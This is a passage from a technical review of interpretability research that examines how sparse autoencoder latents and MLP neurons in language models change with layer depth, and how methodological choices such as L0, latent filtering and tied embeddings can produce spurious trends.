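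The best layer can also depend on the method. *RepBench* (2026) tested how well single latents identify a range of targets on benchmarks not used to select them. For the SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the average scores were 0.648, 0.678 and 0.649, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. L0 was similar at all three layers (43 to 47), so it probably didn't cause the small peak at layer 20. Another set of scores in the same paper rose with depth, from 0.536 to 0.606 and 0.658 at the corresponding depths.

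A peak at the edge of the tested range is hard to interpret. *SLAM* (2026), a method for marking text generated by language models, searched layers 2 to 14 of Gemma 2 2B for latents related to grammar. Latents for word forms tended to peak by layer 7, while those for sentence structure and verb tense peaked at layers 13 and 14. Because the search ended at layer 14, the second group's true peak could be later.

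### Which SAE represents a layer

Even when every layer has SAEs of the same width, researchers have to choose among several values of L0. The canonical Gemma Scope SAEs make this choice easier, but their L0 varies across layers. *SLAM* used sparser SAEs at layers 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 22 of Gemma 2 9B because the canonical ones had an L0 above 100. The L0 of its chosen SAEs still ranged from 37 to 75 for that network and from 53 to 83 for Gemma 2 2B.

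The canonical SAE is reportedly the one with an L0 closest to 100. The reported values above 100 are compatible with that rule but don't confirm it. Even if the rule is correct, it can't give every layer the same L0, because the available values differ. For SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, Hugging Face's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* lists L0 values of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. The rule would select 141, but a target of 96 would select 53. For SAEs with 131,072 latents at layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* lists 10, 17, 30, 51, 93 and 180, so the rule would select 93.

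The SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, also vary in L0. The one for layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B has an L0 of 124, while the demonstration SAE for layer 20, which Lieberum and colleagues link to, has an L0 of 71. Both have 16,384 latents, so someone browsing the two layers would see latents that fire 1.7 times as often on average at layer 4, whether or not the network's features differ between the layers.

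*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* compared layers in a better way, by choosing the SAE at each layer whose L0 was closest to a stated target. L0 still varies somewhat across layers with this method, so a study should report the actual values. Llama Scope has a single L0, which avoids the choice but leaves no way to test whether a trend depends on L0.

*HalluSAE* shows why it matters whether an uneven setting could actually produce the trend in question. Its text gives an L0 of about 30, but the actual values vary between layers. The study defines an "energy" for each activation x:

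E(x) = ‖f(x) − μ‖²

Here f(x) denotes the latent activations, and μ is their average over factual answers. The energy difference between hallucinated and factual answers was negligible in early layers, grew in the middle layers and rose sharply in late ones. *HalluSAE* interprets this as a phase transition.

Uneven L0 probably didn't cause the late rise. L0 varied more in the first ten layers (25 to 42) than in the next ten (27 to 35), and the latents that a higher L0 adds are usually weak, so they contribute little to a squared distance. Activation scale is a more serious problem. If the activations and latent values at a layer are c times larger, the energy difference is c² times larger. If norms grow by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, the difference would grow by about 9% per layer even if the two kinds of answer stayed equally distinct.

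The rule for locating the transition doesn't correct for this. *HalluSAE* places the start of the transition at the first layer from which the energy difference increases three times in a row, and steady growth in scale could produce that by itself. *HalluSAE* also reports a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of 1.64, which suggests that the two kinds of answer do differ. Overall scale doesn't affect this measure because it divides by the spread of the data. Calculating it separately for every layer would show whether the two kinds of answer become more distinct with depth.

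### Which latents get a score

Most studies don't score every latent. They often leave out dead or rare latents, which provide too few examples, and dense ones, which fire on a large share of tokens and can be hard to explain. For example, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* penalized dense activation when ranking latents. This is reasonable for finding useful latents, but the same filter can remove very different shares of the dictionary at different layers.

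Suppose that an early and a late layer each have ten latents, with scores from 0.40 to 0.85 in steps of 0.05, so the average is 0.625 at both layers. Suppose also that rarer latents have lower scores, and that a frequency cutoff removes one latent at the early layer but five at the late layer.

| Latents included | Early layer average | Late layer average | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.625 | 0.625 | None |
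| Above the cutoff, if rare latents score lowest | 0.65 | 0.75 | Rise of 0.10 |
| Above the cutoff, if rare latents score highest | 0.60 | 0.50 | Fall of 0.10 |

The cutoff creates a rise even though the full sets of scores are identical. If rare latents are instead easier to explain, perhaps because each responds to a single word, the same cutoff creates a fall. If firing frequencies follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the typical late latent would only have to fire about 4.4 times less often than the typical early one to produce this effect.

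Removing the rarest 10% of latents at both layers would eliminate the false trend in this example. Comparing latents that fire equally often would not, because a latent that barely passes the cutoff scores 0.45 at the early layer and 0.65 at the late one. That comparison measures how explainable latents of a given frequency are, which is a different question. The simplest safeguard is to report the share of latents each filter removes at each layer and, where possible, the average score before and after filtering.

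The size of a text sample can implicitly filter which latents are compared. According to the settings on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, an auto-interpretability test drew its examples from 2 million tokens. With an L0 of 50, the average latent would fire about 6,100 times in that sample if the SAE had 16,384 latents, but only about 95 times if it had a million. A test that required 20 active tokens per latent would exclude most latents that fire less than once per 100,000 tokens. With the same sample size at every layer, it would exclude more latents at layers where firing is concentrated in fewer of them.

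Some studies choose latents by their activity on particular texts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* analyzed the latents with the largest activations on each prompt. This suits a study of how active latents combine, but it gives frequent latents more weight than a random sample from the dictionary would. If half of a layer's latents fire on 1% of tokens and half on 0.1%, the frequent half accounts for 91% of all firings. An average over active latents can therefore show a trend that is absent from an average over the whole dictionary.

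Monroe and colleagues avoided this bias by annotating the first 20 latents from each of two layers in their chess model. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. The same procedure could compare all eight layers, but it would need more latents per layer. If about 80% of latents were interpretable at each of two layers, samples of 20 could differ by as much as 25 percentage points by chance.

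## Abstraction across depth

The claim that late features are more abstract predates SAEs, and researchers often treat it as background knowledge. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), for example, credits a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues with first showing that shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture high-level patterns. Matching settings and sampling latents fairly isn't enough to settle this claim, because a latent can be abstract in one sense and concrete in another.

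### Four senses of "abstract"

A latent is independent of particular tokens if knowing the current token barely helps predict whether the latent is active. A latent for sarcasm is independent in this sense, unlike a latent for the word "panic". *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) makes a similar distinction between token-level and concept-level features, but follows them over training rather than across layers.

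The other three senses are complexity, breadth and distance from tokens. Complexity is the length of the shortest adequate description of a latent. Breadth is how much the latent's category covers, so "animals" is broader than "sheep". A latent is distant from tokens if it neither detects particular input tokens nor makes particular output tokens more likely.

These senses often disagree, as a few cases show.

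| Latent | Independent of input tokens? | Shortest description | Breadth | Distant from tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "quince" in any language | Partly | Short | Very narrow | No |
| Promotes "your" in many contexts | Yes | Long for its inputs, short for its output | Many contexts, one output | No |
| Any color word | Partly | Short | Broad | No |
| Clothing, or the name "Ernest" | No | Long | Two unrelated categories | No |
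| Sarcasm | Yes | Short | Broad | Yes |

Many people would call the "quince" latent abstract because it ignores differences between languages, but it covers a single rare word. The "your" latent looks complex when judged by the passages that activate it, but simple when judged by the word it promotes.

### Descriptions in a structured language

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured complexity by having GPT-4o-mini describe latents in a structured language inspired by regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

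The language has three basic kinds of term. A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color". A lexeme also matches grammatical variants, such as "colors" and "coloring". A field matches anything in a category, so the field "color" includes "red" and "blue". A description can put terms in sequence, list alternatives, make a term optional or limit a pattern to a context. For instance, the field "color" limited to the context of politics would match "Green Party" but not "green apple".

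For each latent, GPT-4o-mini received ten short passages around the latent's strongest activations, with tokens highlighted wherever the latent reached at least 30% of its maximum. The model was instructed to find the fewest components that precisely describe the pattern, and to consider exact strings first, then variants, then categories.

Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 latents per layer in GPT-2 small and in two sets of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and one with 65,536. In all three, the average number of components rose with depth. Single-term descriptions became less common, while sequences and alternatives became more common. Lexemes also became less common and fields more common. Boggust and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier studies that used probes instead of written descriptions.

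The number of components is a measure of complexity. The share of fields is only a rough guide to breadth, since GPT-4o-mini also used a field for the name "Ernest".

### What else lengthens a description

The SAEs for GPT-2 small clearly show that the same training settings can have different effects at different layers. According to jbloom's model card *GPT2 Small SAEs*, all 12 have the same width and L1 coefficient (0.00008). L0 rises from 12 at the first SAE to 71 at the tenth, as we would expect from the growth of the residual stream, then drops to between 50 and 60 at the last two. Because the SAEs are equally wide, the average latent fires almost six times as often at the tenth as at the first.

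A latent that fires more often probably needs a longer description, so much of the rise in GPT-2 small could come from its SAEs.

Gemma 2 2B provides better evidence because its L0 doesn't rise in the same way. For the narrower SAEs, Neuronpedia lists an L0 of 141 at layer 2 (*gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-res-16k*), 68 at layer 5, and 78 at layer 16 (*gemma-2-2b · 16-gemmascope-res-16k*). If a high L0 were the main cause of long descriptions, they should be longer at layer 2 than at layer 16, which is the opposite of the reported trend.

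The trend also appeared in the wider Gemma SAEs, whose L0 values can be quite different from those of the narrower ones. At layer 7, the wider SAE has an L0 of 107, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 7-gemmascope-res-65k* page, and the narrower one has an L0 of about 70.

Boggust and colleagues don't report L0 by layer or vary it. They could have varied it cheaply using existing SAEs. For layer 10 alone, Hugging Face lists SAEs with 16,384 latents at five L0 values from 21 to 395. At the price Boggust and colleagues give, about $0.0002 per latent, describing 1,000 latents at each of the 26 layers would cost about $5 for each additional L0.

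Polysemantic latents also get long descriptions. The paper's example "clothing, or the name Ernest" and the description "a political title followed by a last name" both have two components, but only the second describes a single complex pattern. Some badly mixed latents got long lists of unrelated alternatives.

Alternatives were among the forms that became more common with depth, so part of the trend may be a decline in monosemanticity. If every feature at a layer needed only one component but 30% of latents mixed two features, the average description would have 1.3 components. Leaving alternatives out of the count would give a cleaner measure of complexity, but not a perfect one, because a single pattern can also need them, as in two colors joined by either "and" or "or".

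Relying on strong activations has a different effect. A latent for animals that responds most strongly to "dog" could get ten passages about dogs and a one-word description. In GPT-2 small, the average latent fires about 500 times per million tokens at the first SAE and 2,900 times at the tenth, so ten passages show a much smaller share of what a late latent responds to. This could hide some of the complexity of late latents and make the measured trend less steep than the true one. But if weak activations are mostly noise, leaving them out would not have this effect.

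Longer descriptions are informative only if they are accurate. The published accuracy scores pool all layers, so they don't show whether accuracy falls with depth. If it does, some of the extra components in late layers may be wrong guesses. Across the three sets of SAEs, the structured descriptions scored 0.79 to 0.81 on detection and 0.77 to 0.83 on fuzzing. The better of two natural-language methods scored 0.85 to 0.86 on detection and 0.85 to 0.88 on fuzzing. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o barely changed either score in GPT-2 small, so a weak explainer probably isn't the main limit on accuracy.

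The descriptions also vary between attempts. When GPT-4o-mini was given different passages for the same latent, it produced an identical structured description only 33.6% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 latents removes most of this noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias that changes with depth.

Boggust and colleagues didn't run a randomized-network test either. This is a serious gap because a transformer's design could produce part of the trend without any learning. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied the same family of GPT-2 SAEs, using activations from the residual stream before each layer. Before the first layer, the stream contains only information about the current token and its position, so no latent there can depend on other words.

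Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens even with random weights, so descriptions might get longer over the first few layers of a random network too. Token entropy, which measures how varied a latent's activating tokens are, also allows comparisons between trained and random networks.

### Token links in the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured distance from tokens without using any text. A language model has two matrices that connect tokens with vectors. The embedding turns each input token into the vector that starts the residual stream. The unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

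Let W_E and W_U be the embedding and unembedding, with one row per token. For a latent with encoder vector eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, Liu and Deng calculated

input scores = W_E · eᵢ

output scores = W_U · norm(dᵢ)

where "norm" is the normalization that the model applies before the unembedding. The input scores estimate how strongly each token would activate the latent. The output scores estimate how much the latent promotes each token as the next word.

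Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group. "Token-coherent" is more precise, since a latent for sarcasm could be meaningful and still fail. To pass, a latent has to meet three criteria:

- Its top ten tokens have similar spellings.
- The embeddings of those tokens point in similar directions.
- Its scores for the top 100 tokens favor a few of them strongly, which gives a low entropy.

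One latent that passes, at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "your" and its Lithuanian and Thai equivalents. It resembles the "quince" case, and it counts as close to tokens under these criteria even though it works across languages.

The latent passes partly because several of its top tokens are variants of the English word. The spelling measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one token into another, divides by the length of the longer token and subtracts the result from 1. By this measure, "dog", "perro" and "chien" have a similarity of zero. A latent that promoted a rare word in many languages could therefore fail if the translations were spelled differently.

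### Tied and untied embeddings

The results depend on the network and on which scores are used.

| Network | Token-coherent by input scores | Token-coherent by output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | U-shaped, average 24.7% | U-shaped, average 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | U-shaped, average 25.2% | U-shaped, average 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Very high at first, negligible after the first third | Near zero at first, over 50% at the last layer |

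In Llama-3.1-8B, the two measures give opposite depth trends for the same latents. The Llama Scope SAEs have the same width and L0 at every layer, so uneven settings can't explain the disagreement.

The difference in embeddings is a better explanation. Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both input and output (tied embeddings), while Llama-3.1-8B has untied embeddings, so a word's input and output directions can differ. Suppose a latent reads and writes along the input direction for "dog". In a tied model, that direction also promotes "dog" as an output, so the latent looks token-coherent by both measures. If an untied model's output direction for "dog" is at a right angle to its input direction, the latent has a high input score for "dog" and an output score of zero.

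Early latents in Gemma may therefore appear to predict tokens that they only detect. The encoder and decoder vectors of Gemma's SAEs are also similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the 9B model, so the two measures cannot differ much. The similarity is much lower in Llama.

The U shape in Gemma and the crossing curves in Llama are probably versions of the same pattern. The Llama curves cross at about layer 11, where both are below 1%. If we count a latent as token-coherent when it passes either measure, Llama's share of token-coherent latents is also high at both ends and very low in the middle.

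### Thresholds from one layer

None of the three criteria has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer of the network and then applied it to every layer. For output scores, they used a layer about two thirds of the way through, such as layer 27 in Gemma 2 9B. For input scores, they used layer 3 or 6.

This applies the same criteria to every layer, but it makes the percentages arbitrary. At the calibration layer, half of the latents pass each criterion by construction, and stricter thresholds would lower the percentages at every layer.

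Liu and Deng tested this by moving the cutoffs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, making all three criteria stricter together. The average share of token-coherent latents in Gemma 2 2B, by output scores, fell from 50.4% to 9.9%. They also checked whether the depth profile changed by comparing each new profile with the original using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the layers stay in the same order. The table gives the lowest correlation over the range of cutoffs.

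| Network | Input scores | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The output profiles hardly depend on how strict the cutoffs are. The input profiles are less stable, but their correlations are all at least 0.87 between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

The sweep didn't test the choice of calibration layer. Cutoffs calibrated on another layer could make one criterion stricter and another more lenient, but the sweep only moved all three cutoffs together.

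The entropy cutoffs for input scores look especially fragile. The entropy of a distribution over 100 tokens can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6052, which it reaches when all the scores are equal. The cutoff is 4.6048 for Gemma 2 2B and 4.6050 for Gemma 2 9B, so a latent can pass even if the scores of its top 100 tokens are nearly equal.

When scores are this close together, entropy falls short of the maximum by about half their variance. Doubling the length of an encoder vector would therefore quadruple the shortfall without changing the order of the tokens. If encoder vectors get longer or shorter with depth, the share of latents that pass could change for that reason alone. Output scores are not affected because Liu and Deng normalized the decoder directions first. The other two criteria are not affected either, since they depend only on which tokens score highest.

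Two further checks support the classification. In the first, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged whether each latent's top five tokens had one coherent meaning, counting the same word in several languages as coherent. Its agreement with the three criteria, corrected for chance, averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this test included only latents that met all three criteria or none, so it left out the borderline cases.

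In the second check, Liu and Deng removed single latents while Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B processed text. In 88% to 100% of comparisons at each layer, removing a token-coherent latent changed the score of its top output token more than removing another latent active at the same position did. The two latents' decoder directions had similar lengths, but the token-coherent latent was at its strongest activation and the other may not have been, which could exaggerate the difference. This check applies only to output scores, since removing a latent doesn't show what activates it.

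### Distant from tokens but not necessarily abstract

The middle layers have the fewest token-coherent latents, but this doesn't show that their latents represent abstract concepts. A latent that mixes several unrelated features would also fail the criteria for token coherence, and so might one that mainly helps determine which positions attention blocks attend to.

An attention block compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, and moves information from the positions that match best. Liu and Deng estimated how much each latent would affect the queries and keys of the next layer. In Gemma, the combined score was low at both ends of the network and high in the middle. In Llama, the scores were mostly negative but also largest in the middle.

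Some latents focused nearly all their estimated attention on ten or fewer others. At every layer tested, removing one of these changed the next layer's attention more than removing a comparison latent did in at least 93% of cases. Middle-layer latents can therefore have a specific function without representing a concept a reader would recognize.

The number of latents with focused attention roles also rises and falls every two layers in both Gemma models. This matches the design of Gemma 2, which alternates between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't alternate layer types or show this pattern, which suggests that the measure reflects properties of the network.

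### General latents that become specific

Balcells and colleagues studied how individual latents in GPT-2 small relate to latents at the next layer. They recorded activity on 10 million tokens and calculated, among other measures, how often an earlier latent fires when a later one does. A value near 1 means the later latent rarely fires without the earlier one.

Some groups of related latents became more specialized with depth. A latent at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. In another group, a latent at layer 5 responds to "special" in several contexts, and one at layer 7 responds to "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

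A rise in description length can reflect narrower categories. For example, "evidence in court" takes longer to describe than "evidence" but covers fewer cases.

Later latents can also be broader, for example by firing whenever either of two earlier ones does. Balcells and colleagues give examples of both kinds of change but don't count them, so their results show that specialization occurs but not whether it is typical. They also note that their measures are correlational and that they have no theory of how specialization happens.

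Differences between the SAEs could explain some of the examples. From layer 2 to layer 4, L0 rises from 19 to 33 and the share of live latents rises from 80% to 98%. The later SAE therefore has about 22% more live latents, so the "evidence" example may be ordinary feature splitting. This explanation fits "special" less well because nearly all latents are live at both layer 5 and layer 7, though L0 still rises from 44 to 57.

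Following individual latents across layers can't explain the average trend, because most late latents don't match an earlier one closely enough for researchers to trace how it changed. At each layer, more than half of the latents have no match at the neighboring layer with a correlation of at least 0.95, and this share reaches 80% in late layers.

In this study, a latent's written label can change across layers even when its activity hardly changes from one layer to the next. One latent persists from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between each version and the next. GPT-3.5 described it as terms related to panic and anxiety at layer 0, the word "panic" at layer 2, and words related to urgency or crisis at layer 4. Someone who read only these labels would think the latent became more concrete and then more abstract.

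A structured language reduces this inconsistency but doesn't remove it. In tests by Boggust and colleagues, the structured method repeated its description of a latent 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two natural-language methods.

### Which kinds of abstraction increase

In one of the two larger studies, descriptions get longer in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B. In the other, token-coherent latents become more common again in those layers. These findings appear to conflict, but they are compatible if many late latents promote one word in many contexts. For example, a latent that promotes "your" might fire after "change", "enter" and "protect", so it would take several terms to describe its inputs but only one to describe its output.

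The structured descriptions seem to miss much of how latents affect the output. Boggust and colleagues amplified latents and tested whether the descriptions matched the text the model produced. The average scores were 0.28 to 0.38, compared with 0.40 to 0.52 for the better natural-language method.

The evidence for a steady rise with depth is therefore strongest for the complexity of input descriptions, at least in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Uneven L0 is unlikely to explain the rise in Gemma, but polysemantic latents and the spread of context through attention could still account for part of it.

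Distance from tokens rises and then falls in all three networks that Liu and Deng studied. The trend in independence from tokens depends on whether we mean input or output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, links to particular input tokens nearly vanish within the first third of the network, while links to particular output tokens grow until the end. Gemma's tied embeddings make the two kinds of link hard to separate.

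The evidence on breadth is the weakest. Category terms become more common with depth, but narrower latents also replace some general ones. A field can be as broad as "color" or as narrow as one name, so counting fields can't show whether the categories get larger.

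## Trends measured without trained dictionaries

A neuron in an MLP block is part of the network, so no sparsity coefficient, L0 or dictionary width can shape it. It is also a sensible unit to examine. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that the block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to align its features with single neurons. In pre-norm networks, each MLP block reads a normalized input, so the growth of the residual stream affects neurons much less than it affects SAEs.

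Even without a trained dictionary, researchers choose which neurons to score, how much text to use, and what counts as active. Most networks also have the same number of neurons in every layer, so a layer with more features has to represent more of them per neuron. A trend in neuron measurements across layers can therefore reflect how many features share each neuron instead of a change in the features themselves.

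Most of the classic studies are from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are now old. A few studies from 2024 to 2026 revisit the same questions, some in newer models.

### How many neurons fire

The share of neurons that fire on a token is the counterpart of L0. It is easiest to measure in ReLU networks, because an inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured it in T5, a Google language model, and in ViT, an image classifier. In T5-Base, about half of the neurons were active before training and 2.7% afterward, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. In every network examined, the first few and last few layers tended to have a larger share of active neurons than the middle ones.

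This shape depends partly on the task. When Li and colleagues trained a ViT on completely random labels, the first five layers became sparser and the last seven denser.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta. In the largest, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers were dead, meaning they never fired on over 20 million tokens. The remaining neurons in those layers also fired less often than neurons elsewhere. The second half of the network had almost no dead neurons.

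The 350-million-parameter OPT model, the only one in its family that normalizes after each block instead of before it, had no dead neurons. A single exception can't prove that the placement of normalization is the cause, but it shows that this depth trend doesn't hold for all transformers, even within one family.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted the neurons active on a single token and the neurons active anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first count by the second gives the average firing frequency of the neurons that fired in the batch.

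| Layer | Active on a token | Active anywhere in the batch | Average firing frequency of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The last two layers are the sparsest if we count active neurons per token, but the first layer is by far the sparsest if we count neurons in use. The same two definitions of sparsity complicate claims about dictionaries, but SAE settings can't cause the disagreement here because no SAE is involved.

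The low use of neurons in the first layer (layer 0) is fairly robust. That layer had the smallest share of neurons in use at all four learning rates that Wild and Anderson tried, although the share ranged from 13% to 37%. This pattern emerged during training. In the first training batch, more neurons were active at layer 0 (97.0%) than at layer 5 (87.5%).

But the share of neurons in use doesn't show how many a layer needs. In another run, layer 0 ended up using 7,455 neurons. When Wild and Anderson trained a new model with only that many neurons in the layer, the layer used 1,364 of them.

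### What individual neurons respond to

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that neurons become more abstract in deeper layers. It describes each neuron as a key, which detects a pattern in the text, and a value, which is the direction the neuron adds to the block's output. Experts examined ten neurons per layer in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They looked for patterns in the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and labeled each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic). Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, while semantic ones were more prominent in layers 10 to 16.

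A second test used no human labels. Geva and colleagues took 100 neurons per layer, removed the last token from the passages that activated them most, and measured the change in activation. The removal had less effect in upper layers, as we would expect if those neurons depend less on particular words. Some of this effect could come from the way attention spreads context through a transformer, whether or not the transformer has been trained.

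The values showed the opposite trend, with stronger links to tokens in later layers. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the token that its value promotes most with the token that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses.

These results concern the kind of pattern a neuron detects and provide little evidence about monosemanticity. The experts found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. Looking only at the strongest activations can also hide a neuron's other meanings. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M for which 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on the same fragment of German words. A wider sample showed that it also responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

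That neuron is typical of what Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers. They used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. For 21 compound words, such as "social security", they found many early neurons that separated the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons singled out "social security" almost perfectly, as expected under superposition.

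Some neurons in middle layers seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Switching off one French neuron in Pythia-70M raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% but barely changed its loss on other text.

This is weaker evidence of a depth trend than it first appears, because the early-layer examples are short phrases, while the middle-layer ones are properties of whole documents, such as their language. There are far more possible phrases than languages, so phrases would probably share neurons at any depth. Gurnee and colleagues also offer evidence from the weights, which doesn't depend on the choice of features. Toy models with superposition have neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, and in the Pythia models this combination is most pronounced in the first quarter of the layers. But a neuron dedicated to one rare word might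 need similar weights, since it must be inactive on nearly all tokens.

Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that respond to between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word, and almost never to anything else. These neurons appear from the first layers onward. So at least some early neurons in OPT look unusually specialized, whereas early neurons in Pythia look unusually polysemantic.

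Size may explain much of this difference. The largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 16,000 neurons per layer, while the largest OPT model has more than 35,000. Within the OPT family, larger models had more of these specialized neurons. Whether early neurons are polysemantic could therefore depend on how many of them the network has. Voita and colleagues focused this analysis on the lower half of each network, so their counts can't be used to compare early and late layers.

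### Follow-ups in newer models

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated some of this work with Gemma 2 2B. One annotator looked at ten passages for each of 50 neurons and 50 SAE latents from layer 13, without knowing which were which, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the latents. Geva's experts had found at least one pattern in every neuron, but they needed only three matching passages out of 25 to count a pattern. Studies of different layers can't be combined into one trend when their standards differ this much.

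Ye and colleagues also report one result that changes with depth. They used RAVEL, a test that edits one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan is in, and checks whether other attributes stay the same. Neurons in later layers tended to score higher on this check, but this could be because editing them has less effect, rather than because they separate concepts better. At layer 13, the edits changed the intended attribute only about 1% of the time, and an edit that does nothing leaves every other attribute intact.

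In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder latents that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In Gemma 3 4B, these latents account for almost none of the transcoder's activity in early layers but more than half from about the middle of the network onward. One explanation they suggest is that early neurons are more polysemantic, so a transcoder gains less by copying them.

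Transcoder training could also be responsible. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the share of latents whose encoders resemble a neuron varies in early layers with initialization and training. At layer 22, starting each latent's encoder at a neuron's direction raised this share from 11% to 92%. Since initialization can change the share that much at one layer, a low share at another layer is weak evidence about its neurons.

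### Why explanation scores fall with depth

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulation score that later studies adapted for SAE latents. GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most scores were low. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8.

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how scores also fell with depth. The same was true of a baseline that used no explanation, a lookup table that predicted a neuron's activation from its average activation on the current token.

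According to OpenAI's summary, a neuron might be hard to explain because it is highly polysemantic or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The falling scores would contradict the claim that monosemanticity rises with depth if late neurons were mostly polysemantic, but would support the claim that features become more abstract if late neurons mostly represented such concepts.

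The lookup table helps to narrow this down. It can store any number of unrelated words, so a neuron that responds to many of them is easy for the table but hard for a short explanation. A neuron that responds to context is hard for the table even if it has only one meaning. In idealized cases, the two scores would be:

| What the neuron responds to | Lookup table | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|
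| One word | High | High |
| Fifty unrelated words | High | Low |
| Sarcasm | Low | High |
| Several unrelated contexts | Low | Low |
| One context that has no name | Low | Low |

The fall in the table's scores suggests that late neurons depend more on context. This is a trend in abstraction, meaning independence from input tokens, and the explainer's vocabulary can't have caused it. If most late neurons were like the sarcasm example, explanation scores would not have fallen. Both scores fell, so many late neurons probably resemble one of the last two rows, but we can't tell which from the scores.

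One test that could separate those two cases is to group a neuron's activating passages by similarity and explain each group separately. Scores should rise sharply for a polysemantic neuron but hardly at all for a neuron with one unfamiliar concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the broader activations of neurons form several coherent groups, so counting these groups at every layer seems feasible. Intruder detection is another option, because people can notice that four passages belong together without being able to name what they share.

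A third test is to search for directions that are easier to explain than the neurons. Bills and colleagues did this at layer 10, where neurons had an average score of 0.147 on a mix of strongly activating and random passages. The directions they found averaged 0.718. This suggests that neurons at layer 10 mix together concepts that could be named separately, which favors polysemanticity as the explanation there. But because they searched for high-scoring directions, they would have found the easiest concepts first. Repeating the search at many layers would show whether nameable directions become harder to find with depth.

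Even the high scores deserve caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fire on all the text that fits their explanation and on nothing else. The explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence still had high error rates.

The decline also isn't universal. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) trained CRATE, a 12-layer language model with sparse coding built into its architecture. Its average explanation score was 13.6 at layer 0, 3.6 at layer 8 and 9.4 at layer 10. An earlier checkpoint of the same model had almost the same profile, so random variation in scoring is an unlikely cause of this pattern. Bai and Ma left out the last layer because they considered it biased toward the training task, so the late rise may be larger or smaller than it appears.

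### What probes add

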